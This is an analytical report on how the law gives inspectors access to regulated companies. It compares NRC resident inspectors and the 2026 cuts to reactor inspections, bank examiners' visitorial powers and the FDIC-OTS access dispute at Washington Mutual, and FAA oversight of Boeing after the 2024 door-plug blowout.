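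NRC lawyers resolved the dispute by comparing inspectors with plant employees. If the plant gave new employees a training course of reasonable length, or an escort while they learned their way around, it could require the same of an inspector. Once an inspector knew the site, the plant had to allow immediate entry without an escort, although nonresident inspectors could still need one in vital, radiation or contaminated areas. Otherwise, any delay at the gate longer than an employee would face was a violation. For damage, the lawyers pointed to an existing procedure for claims against the NRC over its employees' negligence.

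This was the agency's interpretation of its own rule, recorded in a May 1980 memo, and not a court decision. Still, it shows that the comparison with employees was more useful than the word "unfettered." The company and the inspector could each claim to be respecting "unfettered" access, but they could check the comparison against the plant's own procedures, which showed how long an employee waited and who needed an escort.

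The comparison gives inspectors only as much access as the company gives its own staff, a weakness that matters less at a reactor than it might elsewhere. A company that kept most employees away from its most sensitive work could lawfully keep inspectors away too, unless the clause named that work or compared inspectors with the employees who did it. A company could also delay inspectors by lengthening its training for everyone. The NRC lawyers anticipated this and required the training to be of reasonable duration, but a drafter could avoid disputes over what is reasonable by setting a maximum number of days.

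### What residents do in a week

The NRC has at least two resident inspectors at every operating power reactor site. On an ordinary day they check the plant's condition by reading control room logs and workers' problem reports, attending planning meetings and walking through the buildings. Seeing the plant every day helps them notice changes.

Residents fit more formal inspections around this routine. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) describes many of them. Residents check that valves and switches on safety systems are in the right position and that the plant is ready for severe weather. They also observe equipment tests, review the operator's decisions to keep running with a damaged component, and follow up when a reactor shuts down unexpectedly.

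Each procedure sets a range for how many samples inspectors should take. For fire protection, the range was 16 to 24 a year until 2026, when the NRC lowered it to 12 to 20. Since July 2025 the agency has told inspectors to aim for the minimum, which for fire protection is now about one sample a month.

Specialists from the regional offices visit to inspect subjects such as engineering, radiation protection and security. King, the NRC's senior career manager, compared the two approaches by reviewing ten years of findings about how well plants identify and fix their own problems. Of 972 findings, 12 were above the lowest level of significance, and the large team inspections held every two years identified none of them. King concluded that inspectors were more likely to find significant problems during daily inspections and annual follow-ups. This is good evidence for keeping inspectors regularly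 present, although it covers only one kind of inspection.

### The 2026 cuts

On March 25, 2026, the Commission approved a smaller inspection program. King's paper gives the hours of direct inspection at a typical site before and after the changes:

| Area | Hours a year before | Hours a year after |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
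| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem identification, performance indicators and event follow-up | 327 | 165 |
| **Total** | **2,018** | **1,245** |

The total falls by 38%. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, that figure includes changes the agency had already made in 2025 and cuts to security inspections that it considered separately.

The table shows the staff's proposal, which the Commission changed before approving. The staff wanted a 175-hour engineering inspection every year, down from an average of 280 hours. The Commission made it every three years, or about 58 hours a year, according to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the memo recording the vote. The Commission also kept the team inspection of how plants fix their problems, which the staff had wanted to end, but made the team smaller and its visits less frequent.

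Most of the cut falls on visiting regional specialists, and residents lose relatively little of their work. Residents' own inspections fall by a net 232 hours a year at each site, or about four and a half hours a week for the two residents combined. They will spend some of that time helping with inspections that the specialists used to do alone, and the rest covering for colleagues or responding to problems.

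The NRC had political reasons to act. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed it to find improvements in its inspection programs, and a May 2025 executive order directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens on reactor operators. It also had data showing that events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60% since 2000, and that the average rate of emergency reactor shutdowns since 2020 was about half that of the program's first five years. King argued that this record justified less inspection and that inspectors found very little with some procedures.

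Plant performance has improved, but the record supports a 38% cut in inspection hours less strongly than it first appears to. Hours had fallen by only about 7% since 2000, so the data cannot show how plants will perform after a much larger cut. Inspection may also be one reason for the improvement, and King acknowledged that the trends could not establish how many hours are enough. The stronger argument is for cutting procedures that overlap or rarely find anything, because the NRC can judge those one at a time.

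King's paper also lists drawbacks. Without large teams examining a plant's design in depth, inspectors may miss hidden defects and be slower to notice early signs of declining performance.

In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its many reforms on safety and independent oversight. They asked which inspections it had deferred or narrowed, and what decline in performance would lead it to restore a requirement. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026), who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects to the agency's approach to security.

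The Commission responds that it can reverse course. Its staff will assess the new program by December 2028, and the Commission told them to adjust inspections if safety declines significantly. But a hidden defect may not affect the performance data until it causes an accident.

A second change in March affects what the public learns from inspections. Inspectors will generally document a problem only if it had an actual effect, such as leaving safety equipment unable to work. An error that reduces a safety margin but leaves the equipment working will count as minor. The operator must still correct it, but it will usually not appear in a public report. An NRC official formally declined to agree to this part of the plan.

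### A right of access and the hours spent using it

None of these cuts required any change to 50.70. An inspector had the same right to enter a plant the day after the vote as the day before. The right and the hours come from different documents, which different people can change:

| Document | What it settles | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, section 161(o) | The NRC may inspect licensed activities | Congress |
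| 10 CFR 50.70 | Operators must provide an office and access equal to an employee's | The Commission, normally after public comment |
| Reactor Oversight Process | What inspectors check, how often and for how long | NRC staff, unless a majority of the Commission takes over the decision |

The staff's authority over the last of these is new. The Commission used to vote on major changes to the oversight process, but in future the staff will usually just inform it, according to *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Some of those notices may never become public.

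Section 50.70 requires an operator to accommodate inspectors, but it does not set the number of resident inspectors or require the NRC to send any. King's commitment to two per site covers only today's large reactors, and the NRC has not yet decided whether the next generation of plants needs residents.

Leaving inspection hours flexible makes sense because a legislature can't predict how many a plant will need in 20 years, and a fixed number could keep inspectors busy with checks that no longer matter. But an agency under pressure to save money or please industry can reduce inspections much more easily than it can repeal a right of access.

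Congress did set a minimum for one kind of inspection. The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to evaluate security at least every three years with exercises that include mock attacks on plants. The agency kept that schedule when it cut security inspections by about half in 2026, but after the current three-year cycle it plans to observe an exercise conducted by the operator instead of running its own. A drafter who wants a minimum to last should therefore specify who does the work as well as how often. For resident inspectors, that could mean a statutory minimum number of government employees at each site, with the agency free to decide how they spend their time.

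The NRC is rewriting many of its reactor rules, but the overhaul it proposed on September 11 does not appear to change the access clause of 50.70. The regulations site CustomsMobile showed that clause unchanged in February 2026. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reproduces the NRC's list of ten main changes, and none concerns inspectors' access, their offices or the ban on announcing inspectors' presence. A summary can omit small amendments, so anyone copying the section should check the final rule under docket NRC-2025-1138.

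The proposal could still affect inspectors indirectly, because it would reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping, and inspectors can read only the records that a plant keeps. The rule that gives inspectors the right to see records should therefore also require the company to create and retain the ones they will need.

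## Tying access to a charter and to insurance: banks

Unlike a reactor operator, which admits inspectors as a condition of one license from one agency, a national bank (one with a federal charter) has to admit examiners from at least two agencies, for different reasons. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury Department, grants the charter and is the bank's main supervisor. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures the bank's deposits, generally up to $250,000 per depositor, and may examine the bank because it has to pay depositors if the bank fails.

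In principle, if one agency overlooks a danger, the other can inspect the bank on its own. The FDIC tried this at Washington Mutual in the years before the bank collapsed in 2008, but the bank's main supervisor repeatedly hindered it.

### The charter and visitorial powers

The OCC's right to examine a bank comes from visitorial powers, the authority to inspect a chartered body's affairs and make it obey its charter and the law. Long before bank regulation, English law let the founder of a college or charity appoint a "visitor" to check that it kept to the founder's terms. American courts similarly reasoned that a legislature that creates a corporation keeps a right to find out whether the corporation has exceeded its powers. The Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), although it also held that the Fourth Amendment gives corporations some protection.

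Congress put the power to examine national banks in the National Bank Act of 1864, and that power is now in 12 U.S.C. 481. The Comptroller, who heads the OCC, appoints examiners to inspect every national bank as often as necessary. The statute, as published on govinfo, lets them make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. This access is broader than under the nuclear rule, because a bad decision almost anywhere in a bank can lose depositors' money.

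The statute also lets examiners examine a bank's affiliates, such as a sister company under the same parent, as far as needed to understand their dealings with the bank. Otherwise a bank could move its worst loans to an affiliate. An affiliate may hold no charter that the OCC could threaten to revoke, so the law penalizes the bank if an affiliate refuses an examination. The penalty is up to $5,000 a day in the text published by the Federal Reserve, though inflation adjustments have since raised that amount. The bank may also lose its rights and franchises, according to PolicyRisk's *Appointment of Examiners; Examination of Member Banks, State Banks, and Trust Companies*. Drafters can use the same technique for any licensed company with unlicensed affiliates.

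If a bank refuses access, the OCC can order it to comply, fine the bank and the people responsible, and remove officers. As a last resort, the bank can lose its charter or its insurance. Corruptly obstructing a federal bank examination is also a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

### Keeping other visitors out

The National Bank Act also limits who else may inspect a national bank. Under 12 U.S.C. 484, as reproduced in OpenJurist's *12 USC 484*, the only visitorial powers over a national bank are those that federal law authorizes and those of the courts and Congress. In one narrow exception, state examiners may review a bank's records for compliance with unclaimed-property laws, at reasonable times and after notice, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the bank has broken those laws.

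Excluding state regulators spares a bank with branches in many states a separate set of examiners in each. But if the OCC is lax, a state regulator who suspects trouble cannot simply go in and examine the bank. In two cases, the Supreme Court considered how far the exclusion went.

In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that Michigan could not register or inspect a national bank's mortgage subsidiary, even though the subsidiary was a state-chartered corporation. Michigan argued that the federal exclusion protected only the bank, but the Court reasoned that mortgage lending was part of the bank's business whether the bank did it directly or through a subsidiary. Congress reversed this result in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, so state law now applies to such subsidiaries as it does to other companies.

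*Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009) arose after New York's attorney general asked several national banks for lending data to check for racial discrimination. The OCC and a banking group sued to stop the inquiry, relying on a rule from the OCC (2004) that counted enforcement among the visitorial powers only the OCC could exercise. The Court separated supervision from law enforcement. New York could sue a national bank for breaking a valid state law and obtain evidence through the lawsuit, but it could not use its own subpoenas to demand the bank's records.

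A drafter who wants a single inspector can therefore exclude other inspectors without exempting the company from other governments' laws. Congress left that distinction to the courts for 145 years in this case, but it is better to write it into the statute.

### Deposit insurance as a second source of access

The FDIC is the main federal supervisor of many state-chartered banks and examines them regularly. For all other insured banks, it has a backup power, called "special examination" in 12 U.S.C. 1820(b)(3). It may examine any insured institution, without the agreement of the institution's main supervisor, whenever the FDIC's board decides this is necessary to determine the institution's condition "for insurance purposes".

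Congress widened this power in 2010 to cover large bank holding companies and some other financial companies, as Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021) shows. Before examining such a company, the FDIC must review any plan the company has filed for its own orderly failure and coordinate with the Federal Reserve, which supervises holding companies. FDIC examiners may also examine an insured bank's affiliates, according to PolicyRisk.

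Deposit insurance gives federal regulators access to banks that the federal government did not charter, since a bank with a state charter still needs insured deposits to compete for customers. The main supervisor examines whether a bank is sound and obeys the law, but the insurer has its own reason to examine it, which is to judge how likely the bank is to fail and how much that would cost.

### Why examiners rarely need a warrant or subpoena

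Bank regulators can issue subpoenas, but they seldom need one to see a bank's own records. The same agency rates the bank and decides whether it may merge or expand, so the bank usually has more to lose by withholding a file than by handing it over. Perhaps for this reason, banks have not forced the Supreme Court to decide whether banking is a closely regulated industry, although it would be a strong candidate.

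Confidentiality rules make cooperation easier. Examination reports belong to the agency, and neither side may normally publish them. Federal law also lets a bank show its regulator a privileged legal memo without losing the privilege against anyone else, which removes one good reason a company's lawyers might have for refusing to share it.

The OCC has traditionally kept teams of examiners at work all year in the largest national banks, each under an examiner-in-charge. A team spreads its detailed reviews of subjects such as lending, trading and technology across the year. Between reviews, it reads management reports and meets executives and internal auditors. It writes to the bank after each review and sums up its conclusions in an annual report and rating. Section 481 does not mention offices or badges, so this arrangement depends much more on agency practice than the one for nuclear residents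 does. A separate law generally bars a senior examiner from taking a paid job with the bank for a year after leaving the agency, to discourage examiners from going easy on a future employer.

The FDIC's presence at banks where it was not the primary supervisor used to be much smaller. In 2002 it began assigning one full-time examiner to each of the eight largest insured institutions, including Washington Mutual.

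### Washington Mutual, 2005–2008

Washington Mutual (WaMu), a Seattle savings bank, became the largest bank failure in US history, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu*. Its main supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a Treasury agency for savings institutions. The fullest account of what went wrong between OTS and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) is *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), a joint report by the inspectors general, or internal watchdogs, of the Treasury and the FDIC.

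Until 2005 the FDIC was the main supervisor of a smaller bank that WaMu's parent company owned. FDIC examiners got on well with the OTS and often helped with OTS examinations. WaMu then absorbed the smaller bank, and the FDIC had to invoke its backup power to bring in anyone besides its one dedicated examiner.

The statute left that decision to the FDIC's board. But in January 2002 the FDIC had signed an agreement with the other bank regulators that was intended to spare banks from duplicate examinations. It required the FDIC to send a bank's main supervisor a written request and to show either that the bank posed "heightened risk" or that its condition was deteriorating enough to cause trouble soon. Heightened risk meant too little capital or a CAMELS rating of 3 or worse. CAMELS is the confidential grade from 1 (best) to 5 that examiners give for capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity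 and sensitivity to market risk.

The OTS rated WaMu a 2 until February 2008. The inspectors general called the arrangement circular, because the FDIC had to prove that the bank was risky before it could get the information it needed to determine how risky the bank was. The OTS, whose work the FDIC wanted to check, also decided whether the FDIC had proved this.

The FDIC asked for access every year from 2005 to 2008:

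| Year | What the OTS allowed | What the OTS refused or resisted |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | A backup examination | Review of Long Beach Mortgage, a subprime lender that belonged to WaMu's parent |
| 2006 | Nothing at first; after about two months, the dedicated examiner could work on site while OTS examiners were there | Active participation in the OTS examination |
| 2007 | A backup examination | Access to files on home loans |
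| 2008 | A backup examination | Active participation; the OTS also thought nine FDIC examiners were too many |

Relations broke down in 2006. In a letter of September 1, the OTS regional director refused the FDIC's request, saying the FDIC had not shown a regulatory need. The OTS pointed out that the FDIC was not known to disagree with the OTS's findings, and said it would share its results. Internal emails show that the OTS read the agreement as requiring a rating of 3, although the second test did not mention ratings. The FDIC's regional director replied that the FDIC did not have to disagree with the OTS before looking at a bank it insured. Officials in Washington took up the dispute, and the OTS gave way in November. It still required the FDIC to send requests for information through the OTS examiner-in-charge.

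The 2007 restriction was probably the most damaging. FDIC staff wanted to check how carefully WaMu was lending because they doubted that the OTS had read enough loan files to understand the risk. The OTS replied that reading loan files was examination, not insurance assessment. Lax lending standards were a main cause of WaMu's failure.

The FDIC's own risk grade for WaMu, on a scale from A to E, fell from B in early 2004 to C in mid-2007 and E in mid-2008. These grades did not affect what WaMu paid for insurance, because the FDIC's rules based premiums mainly on the CAMELS rating and the bank's capital. WaMu paid no premiums from 2003 to 2006. It then paid $51 million of the $216 million that the FDIC charged through June 2008, and a credit from Congress covered the rest.

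In May 2008 the FDIC first signaled that it wanted a CAMELS rating of 4 for WaMu, because it thought the bank needed another $5 billion in capital. The OTS preferred a 3. The FDIC sent a memo in August, regional officials met without agreeing, and in September a senior OTS official insisted that the regional offices finish their procedure before headquarters got involved. The agencies settled on a 4 on September 18, and WaMu failed a week later. The FDIC had estimated that the insurance fund could lose between $25 billion and $58 billion, but JPMorgan Chase bought WaMu at no cost to the fund. WaMu's shareholders lost heavily.

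The FDIC could have tried to take enforcement action itself, but it would first have had to recommend action to the OTS, wait up to 60 days, and then persuade its own board, which included the OTS director. A faster route for emergencies also needed the board's approval. FDIC officials decided it would be easier to persuade the OTS to change the rating.

The evidence is weak that WaMu would have survived if the OTS had let the FDIC see the loan files earlier. The FDIC's dedicated examiner was writing about risky lending by 2005, yet the FDIC agreed with the 2 rating until 2008 because borrowers were still making their payments and the bank was profitable. The OTS had all the access it wanted and recorded hundreds of problems, but it let WaMu track its own corrections and never took formal enforcement action. Seeing the files earlier would have given the FDIC a better argument, but the FDIC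 would still have needed to act on it.

The OTS also had a financial reason to stay on good terms with WaMu, because the bank's fees made up a significant part of the agency's budget, according to American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs*. Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act.

### The rewritten agreement

The inspectors general recommended that the FDIC be able to assess risk without first proving to another agency that the risk existed. A new agreement followed within three months. Thompson, Murton and Glassman (2010), three FDIC officials, explained to their board in *Approval of the Interagency Memorandum of Understanding on Special Examinations* that the old terms had limited the FDIC's ability to evaluate banks that were deteriorating quickly.

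The new agreement covered banks with poor ratings, banks rated as risky under the FDIC's own models, the largest and most complex banks, and affiliates of companies that had borrowed heavily under an FDIC crisis program. A large bank could therefore be covered even if its main supervisor rated it highly.

At the largest banks, the FDIC could now permanently station up to five people on site where the parent company had assets of $750 billion or more, and up to three where it had less. It could add temporary staff if it needed information that the main supervisor did not have. Adding more permanent staff required the supervisor's consent.

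The FDIC still had to coordinate its work, avoid duplication and tell the supervisor before going directly to a bank for information. But if the supervisor refused a request to join an examination, the FDIC could give notice and proceed alone. The other agencies also acknowledged that nothing in the agreement limited the FDIC's power under the statute. That clause matters most, because under the 2002 agreement the FDIC had in practice needed to ask permission to do what it already had a legal right to do.

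John C. Dugan, the Comptroller at the time, supported the compromise but warned against undermining the main supervisor's responsibility and accountability (Dugan, 2010, *Statement of John C. Dugan*). The concern is reasonable because if two agencies give a bank conflicting instructions, the bank can use one agency's position to resist the other's, and each agency can blame the other after a failure.

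### Changes to bank supervision in 2025 and 2026

The regulators have since reduced how much examiners use their access. Congress had to act before regulators could examine some banks less often, because federal law normally requires a full on-site examination at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. A housing law raised the size limit for the longer interval from $3 billion in assets to $6 billion, and the agencies implemented the change in September 2026, according to the OCC's *Agencies Reduce Regulatory Burden for Community Banks* (2026). Examiners will continue to monitor these banks remotely between visits. As many as 188 more banks may qualify, Sanneh (2026) reported in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*.

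The OCC could make other cuts itself. In fall 2025 it dropped fixed examination requirements for its smallest banks that came only from agency policy, keeping those required by statute. On September 28, 2026, Comptroller Jonathan Gould said he was limiting how many days examiners can spend at banks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). Congress had specified how often examiners must visit but not for how long.

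In July, however, the regulators said they would restrict the sending and storing of highly sensitive bank information as a data security measure, partly by reviewing it on site, as Sanneh (2026) described in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*. Examiners may then have more material that they can read only at the bank, even though they have fewer days there.

The largest change limits what examiners can do about a problem they find. For over a decade their main tool has been the "matter requiring attention", a confidential directive to fix a problem or face possible enforcement. The OCC, FDIC and Federal Reserve now reserve these for material financial risks, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *How Trump's bank regulators are paring back supervision* (2026). For anything less, examiners may make a nonbinding "observation". In December 2025, before the rule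 was final, the FDIC told its staff to narrow their focus, according to a memo obtained by Bloomberg Law (*FDIC Tells Staff to Narrow Bank Examinations Ahead of Final Rule*, 2026). The OCC and FDIC completed their new standards in August 2026.

The regulators argue that examiners had become preoccupied with paperwork and minor failings at the expense of the risks that make banks fail. In testimony published by the OCC (2026), Gould told Congress that the agency was emphasizing examiners' judgment over "arbitrary checklists". He also argues that uniform standards burden small banks, and said in November that almost half of community banks had closed since the financial crisis, according to Newsroom America's *OCC's Gould Vows to 'Double Down' on Deregulation* (2026).

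Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objects that examiners will have to wait too long. In a February letter, she and four colleagues wrote that the proposed rule would "silence supervisors" who can warn banks about risks early (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). A weakness in a bank's software, for example, may cause no losses until an attacker finds it. In October Warren asked the regulators to scrap the limits on supervisory criticism, arguing that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

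The WaMu case partly supports both sides. The bank did not change course despite hundreds of findings, which suggests that examiners should concentrate on the few that matter. But the most important findings concerned poor lending controls at a bank that was still making money. If examiners may act only once such a weakness appears in the accounts, they would repeat the mistake of 2005 under the new approach. Whether that happens depends largely on how readily the agencies treat a failure of controls as a material financial risk.

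The Federal Reserve has told its staff to rely to the "fullest extent possible" on other agencies' examinations when those agencies are a bank's main supervisor, and to do their own only when they cannot reasonably rely on those. The 2002 agreement set much the same rule for the FDIC, and the inspectors general criticized it for discouraging independent review. Relying on another agency's examinations saves banks from answering the same questions twice, but it is safe only if that agency's work is good.

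A right of access is weaker if the company can influence which official exercises it. In February 2026 a group of Democratic senators objected to reports that the Federal Reserve had removed examiners at banks' request. In a letter released by Senator Gallego's office, they wrote that the removals would have a chilling effect on other examiners if the reports were accurate.

### One gatekeeper or two

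A single inspecting agency is cheaper, gives the company consistent instructions and makes clear who is responsible. A second agency is worth the extra cost if it has a different reason to inspect. At WaMu, the OTS wanted to rehabilitate the bank and keep it open, while the FDIC wanted to resolve its problems before a failure became more expensive. The second right to inspect should therefore go to an agency that bears some of the loss when the first agency is wrong.

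The second agency also needs a right of access that it can use alone. The statute should let it enter after giving notice, without the first agency's consent and without proof that something is already wrong. This right should cover affiliates, and original records as well as the first agency's summaries. The statute should also state that no agreement between the agencies can narrow these powers, since the FDIC lost much of its access through a document it signed voluntarily. If the second agency can only recommend action, the statute should let it act itself after a short deadline, without giving the first agency a vote on whether it does.

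Having two agencies offers less protection when a policy change affects both. In 2006 the FDIC wanted to look more closely while the OTS resisted. But in 2026 the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve all narrowed supervision at the same time, under leaders who shared the president's aims. The Comptroller also sits on the FDIC's board. Only the examination interval required an act of Congress to change. A statutory minimum, like the one suggested for reactor inspectors, should therefore bind each agency separately.

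## Tying access to permission to manufacture: Boeing and the FAA

Bank examiners can do much of their work from records, but aircraft inspectors also need to watch people build the planes, because a missing bolt may leave no record. The FAA had long had a legal right to watch Boeing build its 737s, but it had seldom used that right on the factory floor before January 2024, when a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 in flight. The FAA then sent more inspectors and limited how many 737s Boeing could build each month. The limit gave Boeing a stronger reason to change than the inspectors could.

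### What a production certificate permits

A production certificate lets a company build particular models at particular plants, and an attached production limitation record lists those models. The FAA updated this record when it approved the design of the 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, according to an agency statement (FAA, 2026). The company also needs approval before it changes where it manufactures (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). An aircraft maker that wants to grow therefore needs repeated FAA approvals, whereas a reactor operator can run the same plant for decades.

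In return, the company must maintain its approved quality system, whose 15 required elements include controls on documents, tools and suppliers, according to *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General.

The access clause, 14 CFR § 21.140, requires anyone who holds or applies for a production certificate to let the FAA inspect their quality system, facilities, technical data and manufactured products, and witness any tests. Inspections must be necessary to determine whether the company is complying with the FAA's aircraft rules.

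The duty to provide access extends to suppliers' facilities. As with a bank's affiliates, it falls on the company that holds the permission, so the manufacturer has to secure that access through its contracts with suppliers.

This clause reaches more places than the nuclear one but lacks its terms on office space, prompt entry and unannounced visits.

Under 49 USC 44709, the FAA may reinspect a production certificate holder "at any time". If it then decides that safety and the public interest require action, it may amend, modify, suspend or revoke any part of the certificate. The power to amend lets the agency restrict a manufacturer without shutting it down.

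### Company employees who act for the FAA

Boeing's own employees do much of the checking of its airplanes on the FAA's behalf. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program, which began in 2009, the FAA authorizes a unit within the company to perform some of the FAA's functions. Members of the unit inspect airplanes and make engineering decisions about parts that don't match the approved design. They can also issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that individual airplanes are safe to operate.

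Delegation saves the FAA work and uses people who know the product well. But those people can delay a delivery, and their employer gets paid when it delivers the airplane. FAA managers told the inspector general that pressure was most likely at the final inspection, the last step before delivery. Boeing could once submit an airplane for that inspection without notice, which could leave its unit too little time to do it. When FAA employees took over the inspections, they made Boeing schedule them.

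The FAA was slow to deal with complaints of pressure on the unit. The inspector general reviewed 34 allegations that Boeing had reported and found that the agency had closed only 14, after an average of 335 days. Boeing contributed to the delay by leaving out details the FAA needed.

The FAA can take delegated powers back. In 2019, after two 737 MAX crashes that investigators later blamed on new software, it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for that model. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. After each decision, only FAA employees could issue the certificates.

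### The door plug and the special audit

In October 2023, Boeing delivered a new 737 MAX 9 to Alaska Airlines. On January 5, 2024, the airplane's left door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Workers at Boeing's plant in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug to replace damaged rivets nearby. A photo in the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report shows the plug closed again with bolts missing from three visible locations.

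The FAA had kept the job of certifying every new 737 MAX, but it missed the mistake in its check at the end of production. By that stage, an inspector may be unable to see a fault that was visible earlier.

The agency grounded 171 airplanes the next day, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). Over the next six weeks, about 35 FAA staff audited the Renton plant and the Kansas factory of Spirit AeroSystems, then an independent company that made 737 fuselages. The FAA gave Boeing about 48 hours' notice. It usually gave one to two weeks before a routine audit, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), a majority staff memo.

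The audit produced a 116-page letter alleging 97 violations by Boeing and 21 by Spirit. It recorded 23 examples of employees failing to follow a process or lacking proficiency. Some installation plans did not identify the tool a mechanic needed. Cornwell (2024) reported in *Facing skeptical Senate committee, FAA chief defends Boeing oversight* that one door mechanic was measuring a gap with an improvised device and told the inspector that others did the same.

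The FAA needed no new legal authority for this audit and could have sent the same team a year earlier.

In February 2024, FAA Administrator Michael Whitaker gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for fixing its quality problems. Boeing promised better training, simpler procedures and closer oversight of suppliers. According to Whitaker's *FAA Oversight of Boeing's Broken Safety Culture* (2024), the company also identified measures of factory performance, with limits that trigger corrective action. Boeing's chief financial officer had admitted that for years the company put "the movement of the airplane through the factory over getting it done right".

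### How many inspectors the FAA added

At a June 2024 hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell asked Whitaker where the FAA's inspector had been when workers removed the door plug. Whitaker replied that the agency would not have had one on the ground, because it was then focused on auditing Boeing's internal quality programs (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Presses FAA on Plans to Strengthen Aviation Manufacturing Oversight*). He also told the hearing that the FAA's approach had been "too hands-off, too focused on paperwork audits", FlightGlobal reported.

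Whitaker gave Congress several figures for the inspectors who followed:

| Month in 2024 | Inspectors |
|---|---|
| February | About 25 for the 737 line and 6 for Spirit |
| June | In the low 30s at Boeing and Spirit together, up from 24 at first, with a target of 55 |
| September | 11 at Renton, with plans for 13 each at Renton, Everett and South Carolina |

AVweb's *Whitaker Describes Boeing Clampdown* gives the February figures, which are hard to reconcile with the 11 inspectors at Renton in September unless some of the first group were there only temporarily. None of the figures predates the blowout, since the 24 were the first group the FAA sent in response to it. The Senate committee announced that the target would nearly double the number of inspectors, but it was comparing the target with the number in June, when the increase was well under way.

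In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley questioned whether 11 inspectors were enough for a plant with 12,000 employees. Whitaker answered that the inspectors were there to oversee Boeing's quality system, not run it, and that there were enough of them to visit every station and talk to employees.

Whitaker was right that no agency could watch every job. Even a larger team might have missed the problem with the door plug, since Boeing had no record of its removal. The better argument for having inspectors on the floor is that they can notice habits, such as mechanics making their own tools or doing work without recording it.

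### Why more than 300 audits missed so much

The inspector general's October 2024 report found that the FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing's 737 and 787 plants and suppliers in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, when its own policy required only 54. The report still concluded that the FAA's oversight was not effective, largely because of how inspectors chose what to examine.

Inspectors rarely made unscheduled visits or worked outside the first shift from Monday to Friday. Boeing's final assembly of the two models involves more than 6,800 processes, and some take place only on other shifts. Boeing could also reschedule a task without telling the inspector who had planned to watch it. The FAA told Senate staff that advance notice often helps ensure that the right people and materials are available. That makes sense for a review of records, but much less for observing how people normally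 work.

During a visit, inspectors chose what to check based on their own experience and what was happening on the factory floor. The FAA's audit database recorded a process only if the inspector found a problem with it, so managers could not tell which processes inspectors had never checked. Boeing had data showing which areas and shifts at its 787 plant produced the most rework. Inspectors had a legal right to technical data, but they did not ask for the rework data when they assessed the plant's risks.

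FAA inspectors also tended to treat problems one at a time. Of 107 violations involving inspection and testing at the 737 plant, they classified only three as systemic, a label that would have required Boeing to look for an underlying cause. They labeled one problem with work instructions as isolated even though Boeing used those instructions on every airplane. In her office's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, Senator Tammy Duckworth, who chaired the aviation safety subcommittee, criticized the agency for minimizing obviously systemic concerns.

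The FAA's oversight of suppliers also had gaps, despite the access clause. A manufacturer is supposed to inspect the first part from a new production process in detail to prove that the process works. One supplier of 787 fuselage sections did its first such inspection on the 534th section it made. Only one of the seven sections had a completed inspection on file, and it was also the only one without reported manufacturing errors. The FAA manager who oversaw 787 production did not know that the other inspections were missing. According to Whitaker, tests showed that the faulty joins between sections were much stronger than required and posed no immediate danger.

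The FAA accepted all 16 of the inspector general's recommendations. Its newer instructions to inspectors, *Order 8120.23B*, cover risk assessment within a single facility, which the inspector general had found missing from the FAA's earlier guidance.

### Limiting how many 737s Boeing could build

In January 2024 the FAA also barred Boeing from raising 737 MAX production above 38 airplanes a month, which RTÉ called an unprecedented step. Neither the rule on access nor the rule on plant locations mentions production rates. The most obvious legal basis for the cap is the FAA's power to amend a certificate, and the agency could also refuse to approve a new production site. Boeing did not challenge the cap in court, so no judge has decided the limits of either power.

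The cap threatened Boeing's future income without shutting the company down, so it was much more credible than revoking the certificate of a manufacturer that airlines depend on. Whitaker told senators in September 2024 that Boeing would have to meet safety measures before it could grow, and that it could not become profitable without growth. Boeing had enough demand to grow, and still had more than 6,200 commercial airplanes on order in April 2026, according to a Seattle Times report on AviationPros.

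At first the cap had little direct effect on output. Boeing had slowed its lines to below 38 a month on its own, and a strike stopped them in September 2024. The cap also did not remove the pressure on workers. In a Boeing survey of about 2,100 manufacturing staff in May 2024, only 47% responded favorably to a statement that schedule pressure did not lower their team's standards.

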